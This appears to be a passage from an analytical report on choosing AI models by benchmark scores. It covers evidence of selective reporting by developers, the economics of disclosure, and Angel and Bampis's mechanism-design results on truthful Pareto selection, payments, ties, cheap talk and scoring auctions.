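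To test whether chance could explain this, Ho and colleagues randomly divided the benchmarks 100 times for each shared benchmark. The p-values, which give the probability of a gap at least that large arising by chance, ranged from 0.1 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22. The usual standard for significance is a p-value below 0.05. They concluded that they had no statistically significant evidence that developers optimise for benchmarks or report scores strategically.

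With 19 benchmarks, the test could detect only a large effect. If the random gaps follow a bell curve, an average p-value of 0.22 implies that the observed gap would have been significant only at roughly 0.2 to 0.25 units or more, which is four to six months of progress. The test would usually have missed a real advantage of eleven weeks.

The test also counts a benchmark as "optimized-for" for every developer once any one of them has reported a score on it, so it would barely detect a single developer that trained for a benchmark or withheld its own poor score. Training that raised scores equally in both groups of benchmarks would leave no gap to detect. The test did not check for false numbers, since the data mixed Epoch's own test results with scores from outside sources. Google DeepMind, one of the eight developers, funded the work, and two of its researchers were co-authors.

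### What developers leave out

A developer can publish only accurate scores and still make its model look better than it is. In April 2026 CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, and reproduced its developer's score on GPQA Diamond. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, V4 performed about as well as leading American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, which the agency had committed to in advance, its performance was closer to that of a model released eight months earlier.

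CAISI measured nearly equal scores for V4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on GPQA Diamond, at 90% and 91%. V4 trailed by more on three benchmarks that DeepSeek's report did not feature, scoring 46% to Opus's 63% on abstract puzzles, 44% to 60% on translating software between programming languages, and 32% to 46% on cybersecurity challenges. DeepSeek could not have reported the software test, which is CAISI's own and not public, so omission does not explain the whole difference. DeepSeek may also have trained more heavily for the kinds of test that it did report.

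Developers often don't publish results on a model's hazards. CAISI reproduced the scores that the Chinese company Z.ai reported for its model GLM-5.2 on GPQA Diamond and a mathematics contest. But Z.ai had reported no benchmark results for the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, its resistance to hijacking by attackers, or its refusal of dangerous requests. A selector who cares about safety could use all three as criteria.

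*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared several developers' reports with STREAM, a reporting framework for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, and found that the reports varied considerably in how fully they explained their hazard tests. It recommends simple additions, such as the number of questions and the scores of human experts. It also asks for more detail on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out a model's full ability. That detail matters because a hazard test done with little effort makes a system look safer.

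### Should readers treat silence as bad news?

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that sellers who can prove the quality of their goods will end up revealing it. Suppose safety scores of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 are equally common, every developer knows its own score, and a published score can't be false. If nobody published, buyers would expect the average, 2, so developers with a 3 or a 4 would gain by publishing. Buyers would then expect a silent developer to have a 0, 1 or 2, for an average of 1, so developers with a 2 would publish. That would lower the average among silent developers to one half, so developers with a 1 would publish too. Only developers with a 0 would stay silent, and buyers would correctly infer their score.

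The argument fails if buyers can't tell whether a developer ran the test, as Ronald Dye showed in 1985. Suppose half of the developers in the example never tested for safety, and their systems would have scored 2 on average. A developer that scored 0 or 1 can stay silent and look like one of them. If developers with those scores stay silent and the rest publish, the average among silent systems is about 1.6. This is better than a published 1 and worse than a published 2, so no developer has reason to change its behaviour, and the scores of 0 and 1 stay unpublished.

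AI developers rarely publish a full list of the tests they ran, so readers are usually in this second situation. Assuming that unpublished results are bad can mislead them. Z.ai had published nothing about GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking, yet none of the publicly available attacks that CAISI tried succeeded. The same assumption would have been more accurate for refusals, since GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did. Readers could not tell from Z.ai's silence which result would be good.

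A selector can make the 1981 argument apply again by requiring every applicant to run a fixed list of tests. Pareto selection still weakens the pressure to publish, because the developer of the system with the best coding score loses nothing if people assume the worst about the system's safety.

### How common is each fault?

Developers rarely seem to invent scores for the well-known models that outsiders re-test. In the best-known admission of manipulation, Meta's former chief AI scientist said that Llama 4's results came from using different models for different benchmarks. Branford and Kraft (2026) discuss that case in *The Benchmark Trap* and consider widespread intentional misconduct hard, if not impossible, to prove.

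Favourable settings are much more common, and OpenAI states that it reports maximum scores. These settings can raise a score on agent benchmarks by ten points or more, far more than many systems need to reach the Pareto front.

Selective reporting is probably common as well. *GardenBench* (2026) describes evaluation as a largely closed-door practice in which providers often choose what to publish. Outsiders cannot count the results that companies withhold, so there is no reliable estimate of how many are unfavourable.

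## What does the impossibility theorem prove, and how far can it be repaired?

A selector who cannot re-test every score could try to use prices to encourage honest reporting, as the second-price auction does. Angel and Bampis proved that prices alone, with no checks or penalties, cannot make Pareto selection truthful. Prices can make it equilibrium-truthful, a weaker property, only if no two systems can have the same score on any criterion. Angel and Bampis identified all the prices that work in that case.

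### The model

Each developer enters one system. Its true score vector v is positive on every criterion, and only the developer knows it. The developer reports a vector b. The mechanism admits the Pareto front of the reports and charges each admitted developer a payment p, which has one component per criterion. The developer's utility, meaning what it gains from taking part, is also a vector:

u = v − p if its system gets in, and u = (0, …, 0) if it does not.

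The true score vector therefore describes both how good the system is and how much admission is worth to its developer on each criterion. If C = (2,2) is admitted and its developer pays (1,1), the developer's net gain is 1 on coding and 1 on safety. The model has no exchange rate between coding and safety.

Rejected developers face no penalty, even if they lied. Developers in the model also don't care which rivals are selected, so none of them lies just to remove a competitor.

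Angel and Bampis add the condition that an honest developer must never lose by taking part, meaning that its utility must be at least zero on every criterion. The selector cannot tell whether a report is honest, so the payment can never exceed the reported value on any criterion. A developer that reports (1.3, 1.2) pays at most 1.3 on coding and 1.2 on safety.

### Which lies count as profitable

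In this model, a lie is profitable only if the utility vector it produces dominates the honest one, meaning the developer gets at least as much utility on every criterion and more on at least one. A lie that gains on safety but loses on coding is not profitable, even if the gain is large and the loss is tiny.

Consider a system whose true scores are (0.5, 2.5), which B = (1,3) dominates. Its developer gets (0,0) by reporting honestly. If the developer reports (2,2) instead, the system is selected, and the developer pays (1,1) and is left with (−0.5, 1.5). Neither (−0.5, 1.5) nor (0,0) dominates the other, so the lie does not count as profitable.

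The definition strengthens the impossibility result, because Angel and Bampis had to find lies that are better on every count. It also weakens their positive result, because a mechanism can satisfy the definition even though developers might well prefer some available lies to the truth.

### Why no payments make Pareto selection truthful

The proof uses the three systems from earlier. The developers of A and B report (3,1) and (1,3), and a third developer reports (2,2). All three systems are selected. The third developer's payment can be at most 2 on each criterion.

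Suppose first that the payment is above 1 on both criteria, say (1.6, 1.4). A developer whose true scores are (2, 2) can then do better by understating them and reporting (1.3, 1.2), the point halfway between (1, 1) and the payment. This report is still on the front, because it beats B on coding and A on safety. The new payment cannot exceed the new report, so the developer pays less on both criteria and is still selected.

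To prevent this, the payment must be 1 or less on at least one criterion. Suppose that criterion is coding, and consider a developer whose system has true scores of (1, 2.5). B has the same coding score and a higher safety score, so B dominates this system, and the developer gets (0,0) if it reports honestly. If it reports (2,2) instead, its system is selected and the payment is at most 1 on coding and 2 on safety. The developer keeps at least 0 on coding and 0.5 on safety, which dominates (0,0).

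If the payment is instead 1 or less on safety, a developer with true scores of (2.5, 1) gains in the same way. System A dominates that developer's system because it scores the same on safety and higher on coding.

The selector cannot solve this problem by charging these developers different amounts, because they all report (2,2). Whatever it charges for that report, some developer can profit by lying.

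The second half of the proof depends on ties. The developer at (1, 2.5) breaks even on coding only because its true coding score equals B's. If the payment were (1,1) and its coding score were 0.9, it would be left with (−0.1, 1.5), a loss on coding, so the lie would not count.

Ties do not undermine truthful bidding in a second-price auction. A bidder who values the item at exactly the highest rival bid can win by bidding more, but then pays the full value and gains nothing. With two criteria, a developer who gains nothing on the tied criterion can still gain on the other.

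### Why honest rivals are not enough

Only one developer lies at any point in the proof. The developers of A and B may be reporting their true scores throughout, so the same argument also rules out equilibrium-truthfulness when systems can tie.

Angel and Bampis therefore assume distinct values, meaning that no two developers' systems have the same true score on any criterion. The three systems at (3,1), (1,3) and (2,2) satisfy this assumption. The systems at (1, 2.5) and (2.5, 1) violate it because each shares a score with A or B, so the assumption rules out exactly the cases that the second half of the proof depends on.

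The assumption does not make full truthfulness possible, because a truthful mechanism has to work even when rivals lie. Suppose B's true coding score is 0.8 but its developer reports 1. A developer at (1, 2.5) then faces the same tie as before, although no two true scores are equal. Rivals need to be honest only so that their reports don't create such ties.

### Payments that work when no scores tie

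The repaired mechanism charges each admitted developer according to its rivals' reports:

1. Take the reports of all the other developers and find their reference points.
2. Keep the reference points that the developer's own report matches or exceeds on every criterion.
3. Charge the developer any one of these.

An admitted system always has at least one such point. C's rivals, A and B, have the reference points (0,3), (1,1) and (3,0). C's report of (2,2) is below (0,3) on safety and below (3,0) on coding, but it exceeds (1,1) on both, so C's developer pays (1,1).

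| System | Reference points of its rivals | Payment | What its developer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (3,1) | (0,3), (1,2), (2,0) | (2,0) | (1,1) |
| B = (1,3) | (0,2), (2,1), (3,0) | (0,2) | (1,1) |
| C = (2,2) | (0,3), (1,1), (3,0) | (1,1) | (1,1) |

With a single criterion, the rivals' only reference point is the highest score among them, and the mechanism becomes the second-price auction.

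The proof starts with a developer whose system is dominated at its true scores. If the developer lies to get the system onto the front, the developer pays one of its rivals' reference points. The system's true scores cannot exceed that point on every criterion, because then the system would have been on the front without a lie. So on at least one criterion, its true score is no higher than the payment. The two cannot be equal, because each component of a reference point is either zero or a rival's score, and the system's own score is above zero and never equals a rival's. The developer therefore loses on that criterion, and its utility cannot dominate (0,0).

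If a developer's system belongs on the front, the developer's report can change which of its rivals' reference points it pays, but not the points themselves. No reference point dominates another, so a payment that is lower on one criterion is higher on another. Lying can therefore change the payment but cannot make it better overall in the model's sense. Reporting so low that the system is rejected gives (0,0), which is no better than the honest result.

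That still leaves room for lies that matter to the selector. Suppose a system at (2, 3.5) replaces C. The mechanism can charge it either (0,3) or (1,1), since it reaches both. If the charge is (1,1), an honest developer keeps (1, 2.5). A developer who reports (0.5, 3.5) instead reaches only (0,3), is charged that, and keeps (2, 0.5). The definition does not count this lie as profitable, since the developer gives up 2 on safety to gain 1 on coding. But the lie puts B on the front when it should have been rejected, because the true scores dominate B and the false report does not.

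A developer that reports honestly can also be left with very little when rivals are close. If systems at (1.9, 2.1) and (2.1, 1.9) join A, B and C, the payment for C rises from (1, 1) to (1.9, 1.9), and C's developer keeps only 0.1 on each criterion.

### Why no other payments work

Angel and Bampis also prove that these are the only payments that make Pareto selection equilibrium-truthful under distinct values. If a selector charges an admitted developer anything other than one of its rivals' reference points, some developer can profit by lying. The table shows how three other payments fail for a report of (2,2) when A and B are the rivals. The numbers are added here to illustrate the proof.

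| Payment for a report of (2,2) | Developer that gains | Its lie | Its gain over honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.9) | One at (0.95, 0.95), which A dominates | Reports (2,2) | (0.05, 0.05) |
| (0.5, 2) | One at (0.6, 2.1), which B dominates | Reports (2,2) | (0.1, 0.1) |
| (1.5, 1.5) | One at (2,2), which belongs on the front | Reports (1.2, 1.2) | At least (0.3, 0.3) |

The first payment is too low, so it lets in a dominated system at a profit. The second is higher than (1,1) on safety, but its low coding component has the same effect. The third is too high, so a developer does better by understating its scores than by reporting them honestly.

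A payment such as (1, 1.5) needs a longer argument, because it equals the reference point on coding and exceeds it only on safety. The argument uses the payments that the selector would set for two lower reports, (1.2, 1.2) and (1.01, 1.01). Neither payment can exceed its report. Each must also equal 1 on at least one criterion and be at least 1 on the other, because any other payment would fail in one of the ways already shown.

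If the payment for (1.2, 1.2) is 1 on coding, it is at most 1.2 on safety. The developer at (2, 2) would then rather report (1.2, 1.2) than pay (1, 1.5). Suppose instead that the payment is 1 on safety and more than 1 on coding, say (1.1, 1). The payment for (1.01, 1.01) must then be at most (1, 1.01) or at most (1.01, 1). If it is at most (1, 1.01), the developer at (2, 2) gains by reporting (1.01, 1.01), since that payment is better than (1, 1.5). If it is at most (1.01, 1), a developer at (1.2, 1.2) gains by making the same report, since that payment is better than (1.1, 1). Some developer therefore gains by lying however the selector sets these payments.

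The theorem rules out free admission and flat fees. If every admitted developer paid (0.5, 0.5), one with true scores of (0.6, 0.6) could report (2, 2) and keep 0.1 on each criterion. The theorem also rules out discounting the reference-point payments to attract more entrants.

The result applies only to payments that depend on the reports alone. A selector who re-tests admitted systems has information that the model leaves out, and can charge a developer more if its report turns out to be false.

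### Admitting tied systems

When ties are possible, the only systems whose lies break the mechanism are those that some rival dominates but no rival beats on every criterion. The system at (1, 2.5) is an example, since B beats it on safety but only equals it on coding.

Angel and Bampis propose a variant that admits these systems too. It rejects a system only if another scores higher on every criterion. The remaining systems are called weakly non-dominated. The developer at (1, 2.5) can then report its true scores, pay (1, 1) and keep (0, 1.5), so it has no need to pretend to be at (2, 2).

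The variant works because its admission rule matches its payments. A system is weakly non-dominated exactly when it matches or exceeds at least one of its rivals' reference points on every criterion. If the rule would reject a system on its true scores, then the system falls strictly below each reference point on at least one criterion, which may differ between points, with or without ties. A developer that gets such a system admitted by misreporting its scores must therefore take a loss on a criterion where the system falls short.

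However, the published algorithm needs two corrections. One is to compute the reference points from the rivals' own front, as the main mechanism does. The printed version computes the front of all the reports and then removes the developer's own report, which lets a developer gain by exaggerating. Suppose C's developer reports (4,4). This report dominates A and B, so it is alone on the front, and removing it leaves (0,0) as the only reference point. C's developer is selected and keeps (2,2), compared with (1,1) if it had been honest.

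The other problem is that the algorithm begins by deleting identical reports, along with the developers who made them. This is harmless in the main mechanism, because distinct values rule out identical honest reports, but the variant is meant to allow ties. If two developers both have systems at (2,2) and report honestly, the algorithm deletes both. If one of them instead reports (2.1, 2.1), it is selected and pays either (1,2) or (2,1), so it gains 1 on one criterion and loses nothing on the other. The selector should keep identical reports, since neither system beats the other on any criterion.

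With both corrections, the argument no longer depends on rivals being honest, because each developer faces reference points it cannot influence and a tie cannot make its lie profitable. The corrected variant is therefore truthful in the stronger sense, although Angel and Bampis claim only equilibrium-truthfulness for their version. This result does not contradict their impossibility theorem, which concerns the strict Pareto front, but it still relies on their narrow definition of a profitable lie.

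The drawback of the variant is that it admits more systems, including some that no buyer has a reason to choose. It admits every system that ties for the highest score on any criterion, whatever its other scores, because no rival can score higher on that criterion. If one criterion is a pass-or-fail test, the variant admits every system that passes.

### Do benchmark scores tie?

Requiring distinct values is a stronger assumption for benchmark scores than for precise measurements on a continuous scale. A test with n questions, each marked right or wrong, has only n + 1 possible scores, so ties are common when the test is short or when most systems score within the top few values.

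Consider two equally capable systems that answer each question correctly with the same probability. If P(k) is the probability of getting exactly k questions right, the probability that they tie is

P(0)² + P(1)² + … + P(n)².

| Questions | Chance of a right answer | Gap between possible scores | Chance that the two systems tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 95% | 1.7 points | 17% |
| 198 | 90% | 0.5 points | 7% |
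| 500 | 79% | 0.2 points | 3% |

A tie is more likely when more systems are compared. Ten equally capable systems form 45 pairs, so even on the 500-question test the probability of at least one tie is about three in four. This assumes that the systems' errors are independent. Real models tend to fail on the same questions, which makes ties more likely.

The 500-question case resembles SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software tasks. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) analysed results for 173 models on this benchmark and found two leaders tied at 79.2%, or 396 tasks each.

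Models tie more often on shorter tests, even when the tester repeats them. Vals AI's *AIME*, a leaderboard last updated in April 2026, gives results on 60 questions from a US high-school mathematics contest. Vals ran each model eight times, so each right answer out of 480 changes the score by about 0.2 points. Yet four models from four developers all scored 95.63%. Vals has since stopped running the test on new models because scores have become so high.

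The leaderboard also lists each model's input price, so we can draw a Pareto front of accuracy against price. Models near the tie show how much depends on the tie.

| Model | Accuracy | Input price | On the Pareto front? | Weakly non-dominated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 96.88% | $1.75 | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.63% | $0.50 | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95.63% | $0.60 | No | Yes |
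| GPT 5.4 Mini | 95.63% | $0.75 | No | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.63% | $5.00 | No | No |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 94.58% | $0.50 | No | Yes |

Kimi K2.5 misses the front only because Gemini 3 Flash has exactly the same accuracy and a lower price. One more correct answer out of 480 would have put Kimi on the front. It is in the same position as the system at (1, 2.5). The relevant reference point has an accuracy of 95.63% and a price of $1.75, so if Kimi's developer could get it onto the front by overstating its accuracy, the developer would break even on accuracy and gain on price. Vals ran the tests itself, so no developer could do that here.

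Qwen 3.6 Plus is off the Pareto front because of a tie in price, and prices tie easily because companies choose round numbers. Of the leaderboard's models with a listed price, seven are on the front, and the weak variant would add three more.

Longer tests make ties rarer but do not eliminate them. In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) gave 12 models the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions and ranked them under one standard setting. One of the 11 pairs of adjacent models was tied. Both models in that pair, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, come from the same developer, so this was not a tie between competitors. The tie also depended on how the test was run. Across 26 reasonable combinations of prompt, answer order and scoring method, Qwen3-14B never scored below 55.9%, but Qwen3-32B fell to 38.0% under at least one, which put them at least 17 points apart in that setting. A developer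 that can choose the setting may therefore be able to break a tie without reporting a false number.

The best models' scores on a benchmark are often close together, although the usual measures of this closeness do not count exact ties. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, classed 29 of 60 language-model benchmarks as highly or very highly saturated, meaning that the best models' scores are too close to distinguish reliably. Their index compares the gap between the first and fifth models with a high estimate of its statistical uncertainty, which treats a test of n questions as if it had only √n. On a 500-question test with scores near 79%, a gap as large as about 7 points would therefore count as high saturation.

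Akhtar and colleagues found no clear benefit from keeping a benchmark's questions private, although only four of the 60 benchmarks did so. They did find less crowding on benchmarks with more questions, so a selector who wants to avoid ties should prefer longer ones. However, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) describes evaluations on small, specialised benchmarks as increasingly common.

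Tied scores are only estimates of the models' true scores, which Xu and colleagues define as averages over the whole population of tasks from which the test was drawn. Two different models are unlikely to have exactly the same true score, so the distinct-values assumption would almost always hold if it applied to true scores. But the mechanism asks developers to report a vector they know, and they do not know their true scores. On SWE-bench Verified, Xu and colleagues estimated that luck had inflated the leaders' 79.2% by about 0.9 points, and they could not reliably separate the top 13 models, so a developer in that group cannot tell which rivals its system truly beats.

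Even where scores are distinct and known, the assumption gives little protection. Suppose B dominates a system at (0.99, 2.5), which ties with no other system. By reporting (2,2) and paying (1,1), the system's developer loses 0.01 on coding and gains 1.5 on safety. The mechanism counts as equilibrium-truthful because of that 0.01 loss, but a company that adds up its gains and losses would accept it.

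## Can payments make a profit-seeking company honest?

The reference-point payments work only if developers refuse to trade a loss on one criterion for a gain on another. A profit-seeking company makes such trades because profit is a single number. Under Pareto selection, no fee can make honest reporting better for it than lying. Fees work with simpler rules that fix weights or limits in advance, but they make the company honest only about its price or costs, so someone still has to check its scores.

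### What would the company pay with?

Angel and Bampis express payments in the same units as the scores, but they do not say what a developer who owes (1,1) would hand over.

The selector could deduct the payment from the system's published scores. With A = (3,1), B = (1,3) and C = (2,2) on the front, the payments are (2,0), (0,2) and (1,1), so all three would appear as (1,1). Users could no longer see that A is better at coding and B at safety. If the selector instead required developers to weaken their systems by these amounts, users would also get worse systems.

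Another possibility is to charge companies in two resources, such as computing time for the coding component and hours of outside safety testing for the safety component. The vector definition of a profitable lie would suit a company that could never compare the two, but not one whose manager would give up an hour of testing for enough computing time.

The remaining option is to use payments. The selector sets a price per point, and the company decides by comparing two numbers, the total price and the profit that admission would add.

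### A profitable lie that the definition leaves out

Suppose a company gains $1 million from admission for each point of its system's true scores, and the selector converts payments at the same rate. The rivals, A and B, are both reported honestly. The company's system has true scores of (2.9, 0.9), so A dominates it and the company earns nothing by reporting honestly.

If the company reports (2,2) instead, the selector admits the system and charges (1,1), or $2 million. Admission is worth $3.8 million to the company, so it gains $1.8 million by lying.

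In the vector model, the company's utility is (1.9, −0.1). Angel and Bampis do not count the lie as profitable, because the company loses 0.1 on safety. The example meets both conditions of their positive result, since the rivals are honest and no two systems share a score.

The smaller lie of (2.9, 1.01) earns the company the same $1.8 million. Nor does the company have to value the two criteria equally. If it puts weight w on coding and 1 − w on safety, the lie gains it

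1.9w − 0.1(1 − w) = 2w − 0.1,

which is positive whenever coding has more than 5% of the weight.

A higher fee would stop this lie, but it would also drive away systems that belong on the front.

| True scores | On the front beside A and B? | What admission is worth |
|---|---|---|
| (1.1, 1.1) | Yes | $2.2 million |
| (2.9, 0.9) | No | $3.8 million |
| (2, 2) | Yes | $4.0 million |

The fee has to be at least $3.8 million to deter the company at (2.9, 0.9) but at most $2.2 million to attract the one at (1.1, 1.1), so no single fee can do both. Charging different fees for different reports does not help, because a company that wants admission will send whichever report gets it admitted for the lowest fee.

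### Why no other fee works

The same conflict arises however a company values admission. The derivation below is not in Angel and Bampis's paper, but it uses their selection rule and their assumption that a company doesn't care which rivals get in. Let W(v) be how much money admission is worth to a company with true score vector v. Suppose rivals report honestly and all scores lie strictly between the ends of the scale.

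1. With the rivals' reports fixed, every successful report must cost the same. If one cost more than another, a company whose true scores matched the dearer report would send the cheaper one. Call this common fee P.
2. A company therefore seeks admission when W(v) is above P and stays out when it is below. For honesty to be best, W(v) must be at least P for every system that belongs on the front and at most P for every dominated one.
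3. Take two vectors x and y, each higher than the other on some criterion. A rival slightly above y on every criterion dominates y but not x, so W(x) must be at least W(y). A rival slightly above x does the reverse, so W(y) must be at least W(x). The two are therefore equal.
4. If x dominates y, pick a third vector z that is higher than both on one criterion and lower than both on another. By step 3, W(x) = W(z) and W(z) = W(y).

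Admission must therefore be worth the same amount to a company whatever its system's true scores. The fee must equal that amount, because it cannot be more than admission is worth to a company whose system is on the front, or less than admission is worth to a company whose system is dominated.

The systems at (2.9, 0.9) and (1.1, 1.1) illustrate step 3. A rival at (3, 1) dominates only the first, so honesty requires admission to be worth at least as much to the second system's company as to the first's. A rival at (1.2, 1.2) dominates only the second, so admission must also be worth at least as much to the first system's company as to the second's. If companies value admission by the sum of their scores, the two values are 3.8 and 2.2, and no fee can satisfy both requirements.

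Payments can remove the gain from lying in only one case, and that case is of little use. If admission brings every company exactly $1 million, the selector can charge $1 million for it, and no company gains by lying or by telling the truth. The cost of running the benchmarks would then be enough to make applying a loss.

Small differences in how much companies value admission do less harm. If admission is worth between $9 million and $11 million to every company, a fee of $10 million limits the gain from lying to $1 million. An honest company can't gain more than that either, and one that values admission at $9.5 million stays out even if its system belongs on the Pareto front.

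Paying rejected applicants does not avoid the problem. The selector would have to pay them all the same amount whatever they reported, since otherwise they would choose the report that paid the most. A company's choice depends on the difference between its payoffs from selection and rejection, so paying $1 million for rejection has the same effect as raising the fee by $1 million. Setting a separate fee for each company also fails, because the derivation applies to each company separately.

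The second-price auction avoids this limit because it has only one criterion. One of any two different scores is always higher, so step 3 never applies. If admission is worth more to a company with a higher score, the selector can charge a company what admission would be worth to it if its score equaled the best rival's. Only a company with a better system than that rival's will want to pay.

The limit would also disappear if admission were worthless to dominated systems. If customers could recognise an admitted system as dominated and refused to buy it, a small fee would deter its developer from lying. But those customers would have found out the true scores for themselves, so the selector would be relying on their checks rather than on the fee.

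### What can a company credibly say without payments or checks?

Economists call statements cheap talk when they cost nothing to make and nobody can verify them. If the selector can only admit or reject, and the company always wants to be admitted, cheap talk cannot affect the decision. Ball and Gao (2025) explain in *Checking Cheap Talk* that every message the company might send has to give it the same chance of admission. If one claim led to admission 60% of the time and another 40%, every company would make the first.

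In their version, a seller talks to a buyer who faces a fixed price. Whatever the seller says, the buyer buys if the price is below the product's average value and doesn't if it is above. They also show that what the seller says can matter once the buyer can check one attribute.

Unverified claims can also affect a decision if it has more than two possible outcomes. In *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, Lipnowski and Ravid (2017) study speakers who want the same thing whatever the facts are, such as a salesperson who always wants a sale. They prove that such a speaker can gain from cheap talk unless the decision is effectively between two options.

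For example, suppose the selector publishes an estimate of each score instead of admitting or rejecting the system, and a company's sales rise by the same amount for each point added to either estimate. Coding and safety scores are independent and equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 4, so both estimates start at 2. If the company says which of its scores is higher, the estimate for that score rises to 2.67 and the other falls to 1.33. The estimates total 4 whichever score it names, so the company gains nothing by lying and its statement is credible.

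Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2010) prove in *Persuasion by Cheap Talk* that some comparative claim of this kind is always credible, even when the company cares much more about one criterion than another. Suppose the company values a point of coding four times as much as a point of safety. If the selector took the simple comparison at face value, the company would always name coding. But the selector can expect the company to name safety whenever its safety score is above about 2 + 0.36 × (coding score − 2), and to name coding otherwise.

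Naming coding then raises the coding estimate only slightly but lowers the safety estimate a lot. The figures below are calculated for this example using their method. The last two columns show the sum of the estimates after coding is multiplied by its weight.

| What the company names as its strength | Coding estimate | Safety estimate | Value if coding counts 4 times | Value if coding counts 5 times |
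|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 2.24 | 1.04 | 10.00 | 12.24 |
| Safety | 1.76 | 2.96 | 10.00 | 11.76 |

The company has no reason to lie at a weight of four, but at five it names coding regardless of its scores. The selector therefore has to know how the company values the two criteria, which the company may well treat as a business secret.

*Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences* (Barton, 2024) shows that this weakness is general. If the speaker's preferences do not depend on the facts but include small, random quirks that the listener cannot see, persuasion is almost always impossible. It can still be possible in some cases where the preferences depend slightly on the facts. Chakraborty and Harbaugh show that some communication is also possible if there are only a few possible sets of preferences and there are more criteria than sets. A selector who could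 narrow a company's interests down to two known possibilities would thus need at least three criteria for this result to apply.

Even a selector that knows the company's interests exactly cannot learn everything from it. Chakraborty and Harbaugh prove that if the company's payoff is a weighted sum of the selector's estimates, the company can reveal almost everything on all but one dimension. With two equally valued criteria, it could report the difference between its system's two scores. But systems at (3,3) and (1,1) both have a difference of zero, so the selector would estimate (2,2) for each and could not tell that the first dominates the second. Cheap talk could help a buyer decide which tasks to give a system, but not whether the system belongs on the Pareto front.

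A developer with several models can also help a buyer choose among them. In Chakraborty and Harbaugh's example, a seller has two products whose quality the buyer cannot see, and the buyer may buy neither. Saying which product is better raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. The seller earns the same from either product, so it has no reason to name the wrong one. Lipnowski and Ravid (2020) show that, in a symmetric version with any number of products, the seller can do no better with cheap talk than name its best product.

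A seller that earns more from one product can still be credible, but only by being less informative about that product. Lipnowski and Ravid show this with a think tank advising a lawmaker, and their numbers can also describe a developer with two models. Only one model suits the buyer, and each is equally likely to be the right one. The developer earns 2 from selling the large model, 1 from selling the small one and nothing if the buyer chooses neither. The buyer wants a model only if it is at least 75% likely to be the right one.

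When the large model is right for the buyer, the developer recommends it. When the small model is right, the developer recommends it two thirds of the time and the large one otherwise. A recommendation of the large model is then correct exactly 75% of the time, so the buyer is indifferent and follows it half the time. The developer earns 1 on average from either recommendation, so it has no reason to prefer one. The buyer learns something from the recommendations, but a quarter of those for the large model are false.

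### What if the selector announces weights in advance?

Payments are more useful if the selector stops trying to admit the whole front. Angel and Bampis note that most earlier work on auctions with several attributes uses a scoring rule to combine the attributes. In such an auction, the buyer announces how much each attribute is worth, suppliers offer a price and a level of each attribute, and the highest-scoring offer wins.

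Suppose a buyer announces that each coding point is worth $2 million and each safety point $1 million, and that it will score each offer by this value minus the price. One supplier can deliver (3,1) at a cost of $4 million. The buyer values that at $7 million, so the surplus is $3 million. Another supplier can deliver (1,3) at a cost of $3 million. The buyer values that at $5 million, so the surplus is $2 million.

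In the second-score version, the winner must match the score of the best losing offer. If both suppliers offer to sell at cost, the first wins and has to leave the buyer with a surplus of $2 million, so it receives $5 million and makes a $1 million profit. This is the second-price auction again, with surpluses in place of bids.

Asker and Cantillon (2008), in *Properties of scoring auctions*, show that this reduction works even when each supplier has private information about many aspects of its costs. Each supplier chooses the attributes that give the largest gap between announced value and cost, and only the size of that gap affects how it bids. For the result to hold, the score must fall by the same amount that the price rises. When a supplier's best bid depends on what others bid, each supplier's private information must also be independent of the others'.

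The announced weights avoid the earlier limit because they make all offers comparable. The buyer has already decided how much coding performance makes up for a lost point of safety, so it can rank any two offers that differ in score. But Pareto selection was supposed to leave that decision to users. The auction also picks one winner, whereas a platform may want to list several systems for users with different needs.

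The auction makes suppliers honest about their costs but not about quality. Suppose the second supplier claims (3,3) for its system at (1,3) and still asks for $3 million. The claimed system is worth $9 million at the announced values, so the supplier wins with a score of $6 million. It has to match the first supplier's score of $3 million, so it receives $6 million for a system worth $5 million to the buyer. Asker and Cantillon's model rules this out by requiring the winner to deliver what it promised. Asker and Cantillon (2010) likewise assume that the parties can write quality into an enforceable contract.

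That assumption is reasonable for road building, because anyone can see when the road opens. By 2003, 38 US states were using a rule for large, urgent projects that adds the contractor's price to the cost of the delay for drivers. If each day costs drivers $20,000, a bid of $10.5 million for 60 days of work beats one of $10 million for 100 days, because the totals are $11.7 million and $12 million. A benchmark score is harder to enforce than an opening date, because the buyer has to run the test again under the same conditions.

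Setting the weights well is also difficult. According to *Design Competition through Multidimensional Auctions* (Che, 1993), a buyer does best with a scoring rule that gives quality less weight than the buyer really does. The buyer therefore gains by misstating its preferences, and has to commit to the rule before it sees the offers. Public bodies can commit more easily than private buyers because procurement law binds them. European Union directives from 2004 required authorities that judged offers on more than price to publish the weights, or in some cases a range of weights, beforehand.

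A buyer unwilling to announce its weights can ask each supplier for a menu of prices and quality levels and choose from the menus. Asker and Cantillon find that the buyer does as well this way as in a scoring auction that uses its true weights, if the process is an open ascending or second-price auction. But the buyer still has to know its preferences when it chooses, so menus do not help a platform that has no authority to decide for its users.

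They also find that a scoring auction with the buyer's true weights is always better for the buyer than setting minimum quality standards and choosing the lowest price. Under minimum standards, a supplier gains nothing by exceeding them, even if it could do so cheaply. The comparison assumes that suppliers can adjust quality for each contract. A developer that offers an existing model has less freedom to do that, so the buyer may lose less by using minimum standards.

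### One main objective, with limits on the others

Instead of weighting the criteria, a selector can optimise one and set limits on the others. *Utilitarian Mechanism Design for Multi-Objective Optimization* (Grandoni, Krysta and colleagues, 2014) studies such rules, for example choosing the cheapest network whose total delay stays below a limit. Similarly, a buyer might choose the cheapest AI system that scores at least 2 on both coding and safety.

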